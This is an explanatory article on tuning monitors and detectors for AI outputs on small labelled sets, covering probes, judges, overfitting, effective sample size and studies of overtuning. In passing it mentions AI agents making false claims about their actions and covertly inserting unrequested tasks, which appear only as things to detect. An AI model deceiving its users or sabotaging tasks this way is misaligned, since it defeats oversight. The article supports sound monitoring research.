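# Tuning detectors for AI outputs on small labelled sets: when it overfits and when simpler methods do better

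## What gets tuned in a detector, and what counts as few labels

In AI safety work, a detector is any system that scores an AI model's output, or a prompt sent to the model, for a property the developer does not want. The property might be working instructions for a cyberattack, or an AI agent's false report about what it has done. Companies use detectors to block misuse and monitor their own agents, and researchers use them to count how often a model misbehaves. Building a detector requires labelled examples, which are outputs that someone has marked as harmful or harmless. A developer may have only a few dozen examples of the rarer kinds of misbehaviour.

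Developers often have to use those few dozen examples to choose many details of the detector. A configuration is one full set of these details, and tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the one that scores best on labelled examples. Tuning can improve a detector, but it can also fit the detector to chance features of those examples, which is roughly what people mean by overfitting. This risk depends on which details the developer tunes and how many independent examples inform each choice.

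### Probes, fine-tuned classifiers and judges

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe takes the activations from one middle layer, turns each token's vector into a number, combines those numbers into one score for the text, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Training fits the probe's weights, but the developer still has to choose the layer, how to combine the token scores (for example, by taking their mean or maximum), the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small), the random seed for training, and the threshold.

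These choices multiply quickly. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) collected activations at every layer, tried four strengths of regularisation, and fitted further probes on six numbers of principal components (a way of compressing the activations). In a model with 32 layers, layer and regularisation alone give 128 configurations. Many of these may score almost the same on the labelled data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose layer 12 for a deception probe on the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B, but all ten layers from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 out of 1, and layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1.

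Some choices also matter more than others. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Compared with using a typical seed, this lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median reduction of only 0.003. Switching from a plain linear probe to the best architecture lowered the loss from 0.064 to 0.025.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that the developer has trained further on labelled examples. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained such classifiers with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. The developer has to choose the size of the add-on, the number of examples per training step, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the mix of training data. Performance was highly sensitive to the learning rate,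 and the best rate differed between data mixes.

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or classify an output, without training it. The developer chooses the model, the wording of the prompt, the output format and the threshold. Martin and Roger used two formats. In one, the model answers 1 or 0, and the score is the probability it gives to 1. In the other, it reasons first and then writes a number from 0 to 100.

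The wording of a judge model's prompt can affect its verdicts a good deal. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 prompts that shared the same definition of harm and had it grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Across prompts, the share of answers judged harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points for one model (from 13.3% to 37.5%) and by only 2.1 points for another. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or framing changed the share by up to 20.1 points. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which wording was right. A developer who does have labels will be tempted to keep the wording that agrees with them best, which is also a form of tuning.

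### Splits and scores

The standard protection against overfitting is to split the labelled examples into three sets. Developers fit the weights on a training set, choose between configurations on a validation set, and use a test set only to measure the final detector. When labels are scarce, they often replace the fixed validation set with cross-validation. They divide the labelled examples into, say, five parts, train on four, score the detector on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring once.

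Whether a set counts as a test set depends on how the developer uses it. Martin and Roger report that they picked the learning rate that did best on the test set of ControlArena, a collection of transcripts in which an AI agent either does its coding task faithfully or slips in a task that nobody requested. For that choice, the test set served as a validation set. They disclose this, and tuning a single setting leaves limited room for luck, but tuning many settings on a test set of 40 examples would leave a great deal. Kramár and colleagues separated their data more strictly. No prompt appears in more than one of their three splits, they set the threshold on validation data, and every test set differs in kind from the training and validation data.

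At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate (also called recall) is the share of harmful examples it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless examples it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

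A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the thresholds a developer would want to use. Most monitored traffic is harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested a probe for false claims by AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. For this reason, Martin and Roger switch to a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% when they evaluate their strongest classifiers.

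Suppose a developer has 100 labelled outputs, 20 harmful and 80 harmless, and 50 candidate configurations. Misclassifying one harmful output lowers the true positive rate by 5 points, and misclassifying one harmless output raises the false positive rate by 1.25 points. The AUC is computed from 1,600 pairs of harmful and harmless outputs, but all of these pairs reuse the same 20 harmful outputs.

### Three failures that share a name

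Overfitting in the textbook sense happens during training, when the weights fit quirks of the training examples and the detector does worse on other examples. A validation set reveals this. People also use the word for three other problems that a validation set may not reveal.

**The reported score is too high.** Suppose all 50 configurations in the example would reach an AUC of 0.85 on new data. If a developer tests them on 100 outputs, their scores will scatter around 0.85 by chance, and the best might be 0.92. The chance error that makes one configuration look better than another is called selection noise. A developer who reports 0.92 overstates the detector's AUC by 0.07, and this difference is the optimism gap. The search didn't lead to a worse choice, though, because the other 49 configurations are equally good.

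**The search selects a worse configuration than one it had already found.** Suppose the seventh configuration leads with a validation AUC of 0.90 and would score 0.88 on new data. The thirty-first then replaces it with a validation AUC of 0.92, but would score only 0.85 on new data. Continuing the search has lowered the AUC on new data by 0.03. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) formally define this as overtuning and call the optimism gap meta-overfitting.

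Overtuning requires a difference between validation and test scores, because if validation scores matched performance on new data exactly, each new leader would be a true improvement. But the difference can also occur without overtuning, as the case of 50 equal configurations shows. Schneider and colleagues regard some gap as normal with finite data, since the validation score serves mainly to rank configurations and its absolute level matters little for that. So when a published score shrinks on fresh data, that alone is no evidence that tuning made the detector worse. One would have to know how the rejected configurations do on the same data.

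**The detector fails on a new kind of data.** This can happen even when the detector's score was measured fairly and its configuration was chosen well. The plain linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed about 14% of attack requests in short prompts and 99% of those in very long prompts. Its training and validation data had contained no very long prompts. Such a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. More short prompts would not have revealed the problem. A developer can reveal it by testing on data from another source, such as a dataset left out of training.

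### Counting labels by class and by case

A detector's true positive rate is measured only on the harmful examples, so a total such as "one hundred labels" is a poor guide to how well a developer can measure the detector. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of 2,000 texts of which 300 are positive, so the sample size for recall (the true positive rate) is 300. If the classifier catches 88% of those, the 95% confidence interval runs from 84% to 91%. With 30 positives and the same 88%, it runs from 72% to 96%.

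For the developer with 20 harmful outputs, a detector that catches 18 has a true positive rate of 90% and, by the same method (the Wilson interval), a plausible range from 70% to 97%. The probe in *AgentDecept* was tested on 295 honest runs but only 37 deceptive ones, so its 18.9% is 7 runs out of 37, with a range of about 9% to 34%. The problem is worse for rarer classes. When Zhang and colleagues widened the target from false claims to include concealment and evasive wording, the number of positive runs rose only from 37 to 39, which is too few additional runs to tune or test a separate concealment detector.

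Anglin also gives figures that help define "few". Measuring a true positive rate of 90% to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes roughly 140 harmful examples, and measuring it to within 10 points takes roughly 40. If one output in five is harmful, the 5-point margin requires about 700 labels. Twenty harmful examples are too few for either margin, even when measuring a single detector rather than comparing 50.

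These figures assume that the examples are independent, and often they are not. Labelled outputs tend to come in groups from one source, such as a scenario, an attack type or a dataset. Call each group a case. If a detector understands one scenario, it will probably get most outputs from that scenario right, so the fiftieth adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which Anglin traces to Kish's work of 1965. With n examples in total, m examples per case and a correlation ρ between examples of the same case, the effective sample size is

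n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between cases. When ρ is 0, each example counts as a separate observation, and when ρ is 1, all the examples in a case together count as one.

Take 300 outputs from 6 scenarios, 50 from each, with ρ = 0.3. The denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and 300 / 15.7 is about 19. The developer who labelled 300 outputs has the information of about 19 independent ones. The same labelling effort spread over more scenarios goes much further:

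| 300 labelled outputs | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cases of 50 | 51 | 19 | 6 |
| 60 cases of 5 | 214 | 136 | 60 |
| 150 cases of 2 | 273 | 231 | 150 |

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models mention individual people, measured 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 observations carried as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher when one model grades the same item repeatedly, so running a judge ten times on 20 outputs gives less information than 200 independent labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings of an item carried the information of one or two.

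The formula is an approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests whose prompts come from a modest number of templates. She finds that ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 nearly halve the effective number, but she treats this result as a first-order guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly where it matters. With very few cases, the formula also overstates the effective number, because six scenarios give a poor estimate of how much scenarios differ. Anglin applies a further correction for this, which lowers the 19 to about 11.

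Cases have to be counted separately for each class. If only three of the six scenarios produced harmful outputs, the true positive rate is estimated from three cases. Cases also matter when splitting the data. Anglin advises keeping all texts from one source in either the training set or the test set whenever the classifier will be used on new sources. Otherwise, it can score well by learning traits of the sources it has already seen.

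### Simple and tuned detectors

A small labelled set holds little information, and each choice a developer makes using the labels uses some of it up. A detector is therefore simple here if its developer made few such choices, whatever the size of the underlying model. Kramár et al. compared their probes with Gemini models acting as judges, using a detection prompt supplied by colleagues. The judges had no weights to fit and returned verdicts directly, so there was no threshold to set. The researchers also tried eight other prompts, saw no significant improvement and kept the original, which makes nine candidates in total. Even so, this very large model is a simpler detector than a linear probe chosen from 128 combinations of layer and regularisation.

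Fitting weights also uses the labels, and searching over configurations uses them further. Taking a layer or a prompt from earlier work on other data uses none of the new labels, so a developer with 100 labelled outputs who fixes a judge's prompt in advance can use all 100 as a test set. If the developer instead runs all 50 configurations on those outputs and keeps the best one, the outputs have served as a validation set, and none are left for testing.

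## Why the best score on a few examples misleads

When a developer tries many configurations and keeps the one with the best score, part of its lead over the others is usually due to chance. With only a few dozen labelled examples, chance can account for most of that lead.

### Luck in one score and in fifty

Suppose a detector would catch a share p of all the harmful outputs it might meet, and a developer tests it on n of them, drawn independently. The share it catches in the test will scatter around p with a standard deviation of

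√(p(1 − p)/n)

which statisticians call the standard error. For p = 0.8 and n = 20 it is 0.089, or about 9 percentage points, so a detector that truly catches 80% will often score 70% or 90%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many harmful outputs.

Suppose a developer tests 50 configurations on 20 harmful outputs each. Each configuration truly catches 80% of harmful outputs, and their errors are independent. A configuration catches all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, and exactly 19 with probability 20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2, or 5.8%, so it scores 19 or more about 6.9% of the time. The chance that all 50 score below 19 is (1 − 0.069)⁵⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one scores 19 or more is about 97%. Similarly, the chance that at least one scores a perfect 20 is about 44%.

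The highest of the 50 scores averages about 97%, 17 points above what any of the configurations would achieve on new data. With 500 harmful outputs, this gap would be about 4 points.

### When choosing still helps

Real configurations do differ, and some of the winner's lead may be genuine. Suppose that the true rates of the candidates vary around their average with standard deviation τ, and that chance adds an error with standard deviation σ to each score. If one configuration scores higher than the average, the share of that advantage that one should expect to be real is

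τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ = 0.03, about two thirds of the configurations lie within 3 points of the average. With 20 harmful outputs and rates near 80%, σ² is 0.008 and the ratio is about 10%, so a configuration that scores 10 points above the average is probably about 1 point better than average. With 500 harmful outputs, the ratio is about 74%, and the same 10-point lead would mean the configuration is more than 7 points better.

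The formula assumes that true rates and errors follow normal distributions, and that the errors are independent and have the same spread for every candidate. These assumptions are rough for 20 outputs, where a score can take only 21 values and cannot exceed 100%. But the result doesn't depend much on them, since the ratios are again about 10% and 74% if the true rates instead follow a beta distribution (which stays between 0 and 1) with the same mean and spread.

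In this example, the winner among 50 configurations on 20 outputs would truly be about 2 points better than a typical candidate, on average. With 500 outputs it would be about 6 points better, and a developer who knew the true rates could gain nearly 7. Choosing by score on 20 outputs therefore still beats choosing at random, but developers seldom start from a random configuration. If earlier work has supplied a default that is 3 points better than the typical candidate, replacing it with the winner on 20 outputs makes the detector 1 point worse on average, while using the winner on 500 makes it about 3 points better.

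Developers rarely know τ. They can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed scores, but this fails on very small sets. The variance of 50 independent scores has a chance error of about 20%. In the example with 20 outputs, that error is about 0.0018, twice the size of τ², so the developer cannot tell whether the candidates differ.

### Counting configurations

How much worse does the problem get as the search grows? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, gives a limit for a single configuration. The chance that its score misses its true rate by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With K configurations, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

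ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K scores lie within ε of their true rates, including the highest one. For δ = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are:

| Configurations | 20 outputs | 100 outputs | 500 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 44 | 19 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 55 | 25 | 11 | 2.5 |

The margin grows slowly with K because the probability of a chance error falls exponentially with the square of its size, so a slightly wider margin is enough to cover many more configurations. Going from 50 configurations to 5,000 widens the margin by about 27%, which the developer could offset with about 60% more labels. Trying somewhat fewer configurations doesn't help much when labels are very few. Cutting the search from 50 configurations to 10 narrows the margin on 20 outputs only from 44 points to 39.

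These margins are worst cases, and the actual gap is usually smaller, like the 17 points above. K must also include every version the developer scored, even those they dropped. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that people often experiment informally with ways of preparing their data without realising that this is tuning. For a detector, this might mean trying it with and without the system prompt, or cutting long transcripts at different lengths.

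### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The calculation with 50 configurations assumed independent errors, but real configurations tend to miss the same difficult outputs. If all 50 were copies of one detector, the chance that any scored 19 or more would be 7% instead of 97%. For most searches, the chance is probably between these two figures.

Shared errors also make comparisons more precise, because they cancel when the developer subtracts one score from another. If two configurations each catch 80% of outputs and their errors are independent, exactly one of them catches a given output 32% of the time. The difference between their scores on 20 outputs then has a standard error of √(0.32/20), or about 13 points. If they disagree on only 10% of outputs, the standard error falls to √(0.10/20), or about 7 points. When the errors have correlation r, σ² in the shrinkage ratio becomes σ²(1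 − r). With 10% disagreement, r is about 0.69, which raises the expected real share of an advantage from 10% to 26%. Paired tests gain this precision by comparing two detectors output by output.

This benefit has two limits. First, candidates with similar errors usually have similar true rates, so there is less to gain by choosing between them. The ten neighbouring layers that all gave near-perfect deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B are probably an example. Second, shared luck does not cancel from the reported score. If the 20 outputs happen to be easy, every configuration will score too high, and comparing them won't reveal it.

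### When a better score means a worse detector

Under the assumptions of the shrinkage ratio, the configuration with the highest score is always the best bet, even if most of its lead is luck. Ng (1997), in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation Data*, showed that this can be false when the validation data contain noise and there are many candidates. For example, if 2 of 20 validation labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 18, and any detector that scores 20 must have misclassified two outputs. Labels for harm or deception often depend on an annotator's judgement, so a few of the 20 could easily be wrong.

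Ng proposed LOOCVCV, an algorithm designed to pick a candidate that scores somewhat below the best. It uses leave-one-out cross-validation (holding out one example at a time) to estimate how many candidates one can compare before the top scorer starts to do worse on new data. In Ng's experiments on one domain, this consistently beat picking the candidate with the lowest validation error, even with reasonably large validation sets. Schneider and colleagues add that the advantage appeared on noisy synthetic data, and that the method can be too conservative when there is little noise.

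In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a kernel classifier on each of 1,000 synthetic datasets of 64 examples. This type of classifier labels an example by its similarity to the training examples. They adjusted its hyperparameters step by step to lower the cross-validation error. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. This type of classifier could do well on the task. With 4,096 training examples and hyperparameters tuned on the true test error, it misclassified 12.50% of examples, close to the lowest possible rate of 12.38%.

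Cawley and Talbot ran another simulation to isolate the effect of the validation set. They kept one training set of 256 examples and chose two hyperparameters using 100 different validation sets of 64. Averaged over these sets, the validation error closely followed the true error, so the scores of fixed settings had no systematic bias. Most individual sets led to good choices, but a few led to classifiers that were severely underfitted or overfitted. With validation sets of 256, the choices clustered more tightly around the best settings. Selection noise can therefore leave a developer with a detector that is either too simple or too complex.

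Extra complexity did hurt performance on real data. The same study compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets with 140 to 1,300 training examples. The simple version used one similarity scale for all features, while the flexible one tuned a separate scale for each feature, up to 60 in total. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible one could never do worse. The flexible version had the better average selection score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but it had a higher test error on 8 of those 11. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples, the simple version misclassified 16.7% of new examples and the flexible one 22.8%. The flexible version had its largest advantages on the two datasets with the most training examples (1,000 and 1,300), although only one of these advantages was statistically significant. The extra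 settings seem to have helped mainly where there was enough data to tune them.

Tuning just two hyperparameters was enough to make reported results too optimistic. Cawley and Talbot chose the values once using all the data, then cross-validated with those values fixed. On all 13 datasets, this gave a lower estimated error than choosing the values again within each round (nested cross-validation). The difference was mostly a few tenths of a percentage point, but it reached 1.2 points on a breast cancer dataset.

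### Changing a detector after seeing its scores

All the formulas so far assume that the developer fixed the candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, people look at how a detector did, change something and test it again on the same labels. This adaptive reuse is, in principle, much more dangerous. For a fixed list of k candidates, the optimism gap grows at most like √(ln k / n). For k adaptively chosen classifiers and two classes, Feldman and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case gap is on the order of √(k/n). They also prove a smaller bound for problems with many classes, but it doesn't help a detector that only separates harmful from harmless outputs.

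*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) names the boosting attack as one procedure that reaches this worst case. In a simple version, someone guesses the labels of 20 outputs by flipping coins and learns only the overall accuracy. They do this 50 times, reverse every set of guesses that scored below 50%, and take a majority vote for each output. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, and the vote combines this information. On average, the vote will match about 90% of the 20 labels, although the method has learned nothing about harmful outputs and would be right half the time on new ones. Picking the best of the 50 sets of guesses would give about 75%.

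Nobody builds a detector this way, but a developer who makes a series of small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score is also combining many pieces of feedback about the same labels. How close ordinary tuning comes to the worst case has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from much larger test sets.

### Why machine learning competitions show little overfitting

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, splits each test set into a public and a private part. Participants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the public part throughout the competition. Their scores on the private part decide the final ranking and stay hidden until the end. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting.

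*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little overfitting when it systematically compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Its most detailed analysis covers 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but five of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, with no clear tendency for public scores to be higher. In the four with the most submissions, even the top tenth of submissions by public score showed gaps of only about 1 point. The most popular competition had k = 35,247 submissions and n = 249,344 public test examples, so √(k/n) is about 0.38. In the adaptive worst case, public scores could therefore be tens of points too high, but no overstatement near that size occurred.

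Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each search, they tried 30 random configurations and compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised test accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, an image recognition benchmark, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a smaller benchmark for recognising paraphrases. The models' rankings barely changed.

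The main reason is that the candidates were far from independent. On CIFAR-10, one configuration often did best on both sets, and the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of searches, nearly always because they had picked the same configuration. On MRPC, they gave the same score in only 13% of searches, which Fregonara and colleagues attribute to smaller evaluation sets and noisier training. They also caution that manual tuning or a search algorithm that uses earlier scores could overfit more than random search, which ignores them.

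These results are good evidence that reusing a test set doesn't always ruin it, but they don't carry over to a few dozen labels. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, the public test sets ranged from 3,171 examples to about 530,000. Of the five competitions with unusually large gaps, one had a non-random split. Roelofs and colleagues treated the other four as outliers because their test sets were effectively very small, but these are the sets most like a detector developer's. One had a public set of 90 examples, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

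Those four gaps don't prove that participants overfitted, either, because scores on so few examples are too noisy to settle the question. With 100 examples, the private set can easily turn out harder than the public one, which lowers every submission's private score. In at least two of the four, the gap was also smaller among the best submissions, where one would expect overfitting to be worst.

Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives the same figure as a typical minimum in machine learning, and says there is little cause for concern at that size if the models were designed without looking at the test set. Under the uniform bound, 35,247 submissions fixed in advance would all score within about 0.5 percentage points of their true accuracy on 249,344 examples. The margin is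 44 percentage points for 50 configurations tested on 20 harmful outputs.

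## How often hyperparameter search makes things worse

Selection noise can lead a search to replace a good configuration with a worse one, but the formulas don't give the frequency of this in practice. Measuring it requires search records that include each configuration's validation score and its score on test data the search never used. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of such records. They found that overtuning is usually mild or absent, but a minority of searches end with a configuration worse than the first one they tried.

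### Three ways to measure the loss

At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Schneider and colleagues compare the test errors of successive leaders:

- overtuning = test error of the final leader − lowest test error of any leader so far
- relative overtuning = overtuning / (test error of the first configuration − lowest test error of any leader so far)
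- test regret = test error of the final leader − lowest test error of any configuration tried

Suppose a search starts from a default configuration with a test error of 0.30. At one point the leader, meaning the configuration with the best validation score so far, has a test error of 0.24, but the final leader has a test error of 0.27. Overtuning is the difference, 0.03. The earlier leader improved on the default by 0.06, so relative overtuning is 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5, which means the search lost half of that improvement. At 1 it would have lost all of it, and above 1 the final leader would be worse than the default. If the search also tried a configuration with a test error of 0.22 that never led because of an unlucky validation score, test regret is 0.27 - 0.22 = 0.05.

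A search can overtune and still be worth running. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries only one configuration, and so by definition cannot overtune, and gets a test error of 0.35. Another developer tries ten, passes over a leader with a test error of 0.20 and ends with one at 0.22. The second developer has overtuned but still has a much better result. Relative overtuning can also exaggerate small losses. If the default has a test error of 0.300, the best leader 0.298 and the final one 0.302, relative overtuning is 2, although the final configuration is only 0.2 percentage points worse than the default.

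### Results from seven collections

Most of the searches tuned models for tabular data (rows of examples with columns of features), and one collection covers larger neural networks. Each search covered between about 29 and 62,208 configurations. Every search picked configurations either at random or from a fixed grid that Schneider and colleagues could replay in random order.

About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, which means the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with. Results differed a lot between collections. One that tuned small neural networks on four regression datasets showed almost no overtuning. In two others, more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began. Binary classification, which includes separating harmful from harmless outputs, was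 generally more prone to overtuning than regression or problems with many classes.

These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no leader beat the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001 (for metrics such as accuracy, which run from 0 to 1). Relative overtuning is undefined or unstable for those searches because its denominator is zero or close to it. Out of 100 searches, about 38 are therefore excluded, and about 6 of the other 62 end worse than they began. The 38 include searches that changed nothing important, but also any search whose first configuration was the best leader it ever had, and some of those must have ended with something worse. The share of all searches that did harm is therefore between 6% and 45%, and the published figures don't allow a narrower estimate.

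In at least two of the collections, Schneider and colleagues removed the default settings and started each search from a random configuration. A random configuration is usually easier to beat than a carefully chosen default, so a developer who starts from a good default probably has a more than 10% risk of ending up with worse settings.

### What makes overtuning more likely

One of the seven collections can be examined more closely because it varies several factors systematically. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) used ten large datasets for binary classification. From each, it set aside 5,000 examples as a test set and used 500, 1,000 or 5,000 others for the search. It tuned four kinds of classifier: Elastic Net (a regularised linear model), a small neural network, and XGBoost and CatBoost,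 which both add up many small decision trees. It used three metrics and four ways of validating, from a single split that holds out 20% of the examples to five-fold cross-validation repeated five times. Each combination was repeated ten times, for a total of 14,400 searches of 500 configurations each.

Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to predict whether a search had overtuned and another to predict the size of relative overtuning where it occurred. Exponentiating the models' coefficients gives the ratios below. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an odds ratio of 5 means that the odds, not the probability, are five times as high.

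| Comparison | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning, if any |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost against Elastic Net | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |
| XGBoost against Elastic Net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| Neural network against Elastic Net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| AUC against accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss against accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| Five random splits against one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation against one split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
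| Repeated cross-validation against one split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| 1,000 examples against 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples against 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |

For a typical dataset with 500 examples, a single split and accuracy as the metric, the fitted probability of overtuning after 500 configurations is 34% for Elastic Net and 72% for CatBoost. Repeated cross-validation lowers CatBoost's figure to 62%, and ten times as many examples lower it to 58%. The choice between these two classifiers therefore mattered more than the extra data. These probabilities are rough because the statistical model used to estimate them assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the others.

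Relative overtuning is large whenever there is little to gain from tuning, so CatBoost's ratio of 14.8 doesn't imply a large absolute loss. Compared with Elastic Net, average test regret was only 0.7 points higher for CatBoost, 0.4 for XGBoost and 1.2 for the neural network. Elastic Net's low regret means that the search picked nearly the best of its configurations, but all of them might still be worse than a mediocre CatBoost configuration.

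Using log loss instead of accuracy slightly raised the odds of overtuning but more than halved its size. Log loss penalises a classifier according to the probability it gave to the wrong answer, so a confident mistake is penalised more than a narrow one. Accuracy counts both as one error, so each validation example provides less information.

Longer searches overtuned more often, up to a point. In the fitted curve, the odds of overtuning are 1.2 times their starting value after 50 configurations, peak at about 2.4 times near 380, and then level off. Stopping at 50 configurations instead of 500 cuts the odds by about 43%, nearly as much as having ten times the data. But a shorter search may also miss better configurations, and overtuning doesn't measure that loss because it only considers configurations the search tried.

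Fregonara and colleagues also found that search length mattered little beyond a certain point. In one search, choosing a configuration on the validation set gave the same test score as choosing it on the test set in 57% of runs with 30 configurations and 53% with 100. But they also enlarged the datasets for the longer search, which could have hidden an effect of search length.

In the factorial data, overfitting also distorts the reported score more than it harms the detector. With CatBoost, AUC, 500 examples and a single split, the fitted optimism gap is about 7 points, while test regret is about 3. For Elastic Net and accuracy, the figures are about 3 points and 1 point. A developer in this position would choose a reasonably good configuration but badly overestimate its performance.

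### Searches that use earlier scores

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next configuration to try. Fregonara and colleagues cautioned that this could overfit more than random search.

Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, using AUC and 250 configurations per search. The odds of any overtuning were 1.09 times as high with HEBO as with random search, and 1.21 times as high with SMAC3. But when overtuning occurred, its relative size was about a quarter smaller with both Bayesian optimisers. The researchers suggest that the optimisers' statistical model may smooth over some of the noise in the validation scores and so steer the search towards regions where many configurations do well.

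HEBO also had slightly lower test regret than random search (by 0.2 points), while SMAC3 showed no clear difference. This comparison is limited because test regret measures each search only against the configurations it tried. Schneider and colleagues warn that when two methods try different configurations, one has to compare the test scores of their final choices. Nagler and colleagues did so and found that both optimisers generally beat random search on test data. So on datasets of 500 examples or more, Bayesian optimisation seems to produce slightly more frequent but smaller mistakes, and better classifiers overall.

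Stopping a search early did not reliably help. Schneider and colleagues added a rule to HEBO that ends the search when the expected remaining improvement is small compared with the noise in cross-validation. The rule cut the odds of overtuning by about 40%, but the final configuration did worse on test data nearly as often as it did better, because some searches stopped before they had found a good configuration.

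### When fresh splits help

Developers normally test every configuration on the same validation examples, so that an unusually easy or hard set affects all the scores they compare similarly. Nagler and colleagues studied drawing a new random split for each configuration instead, which they call reshuffling.

With a single split that holds out 20% of the examples, reshuffling makes the errors of different configurations less alike, because two random fifths of a dataset share only a fifth of their members. In the large-sample theory of Nagler and colleagues, the correlation between two configurations' errors falls to a fifth of its value without reshuffling. Reshuffling doesn't make any one score more precise. Under five-fold cross-validation, it has almost no effect, because every example is used for validation once whether or not the folds change.

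Less correlated errors can help or hurt. If a fixed split happens to penalise all the good configurations at once, the search will choose from a worse region. Reshuffling protects against this. It helps most when many configurations are nearly equally good, the scores are noisy, and neighbouring configurations' errors are not very similar. When the errors are strongly correlated, a fixed split preserves the ranking well, and reshuffling only adds noise to the comparison. Simulations by Nagler and colleagues agreed with both predictions.

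In their experiments on real data with AUC as the metric, reshuffling a single split gave test scores about as good as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which trains five times as many models. For log loss, reshuffling rarely helped, and it usually hurt when samples were small. Schneider and colleagues found a similar contrast. Reshuffling slightly raised the odds of overtuning across all settings (by about 4%), but with a single split and AUC, it lowered them by about 23% and reduced test regret by 0.6 points.

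In the same setting, reshuffling increased the optimism gap by 5.5 points. When errors are less correlated, a search has more separate chances of a lucky score, so the winner's score is more inflated even though the winner is a better choice. A developer who reshuffles therefore has a greater need for a separate test set. If there is enough compute for cross-validation, as there usually is for small probes, there is little reason to reshuffle.

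### Choices missing from the search log

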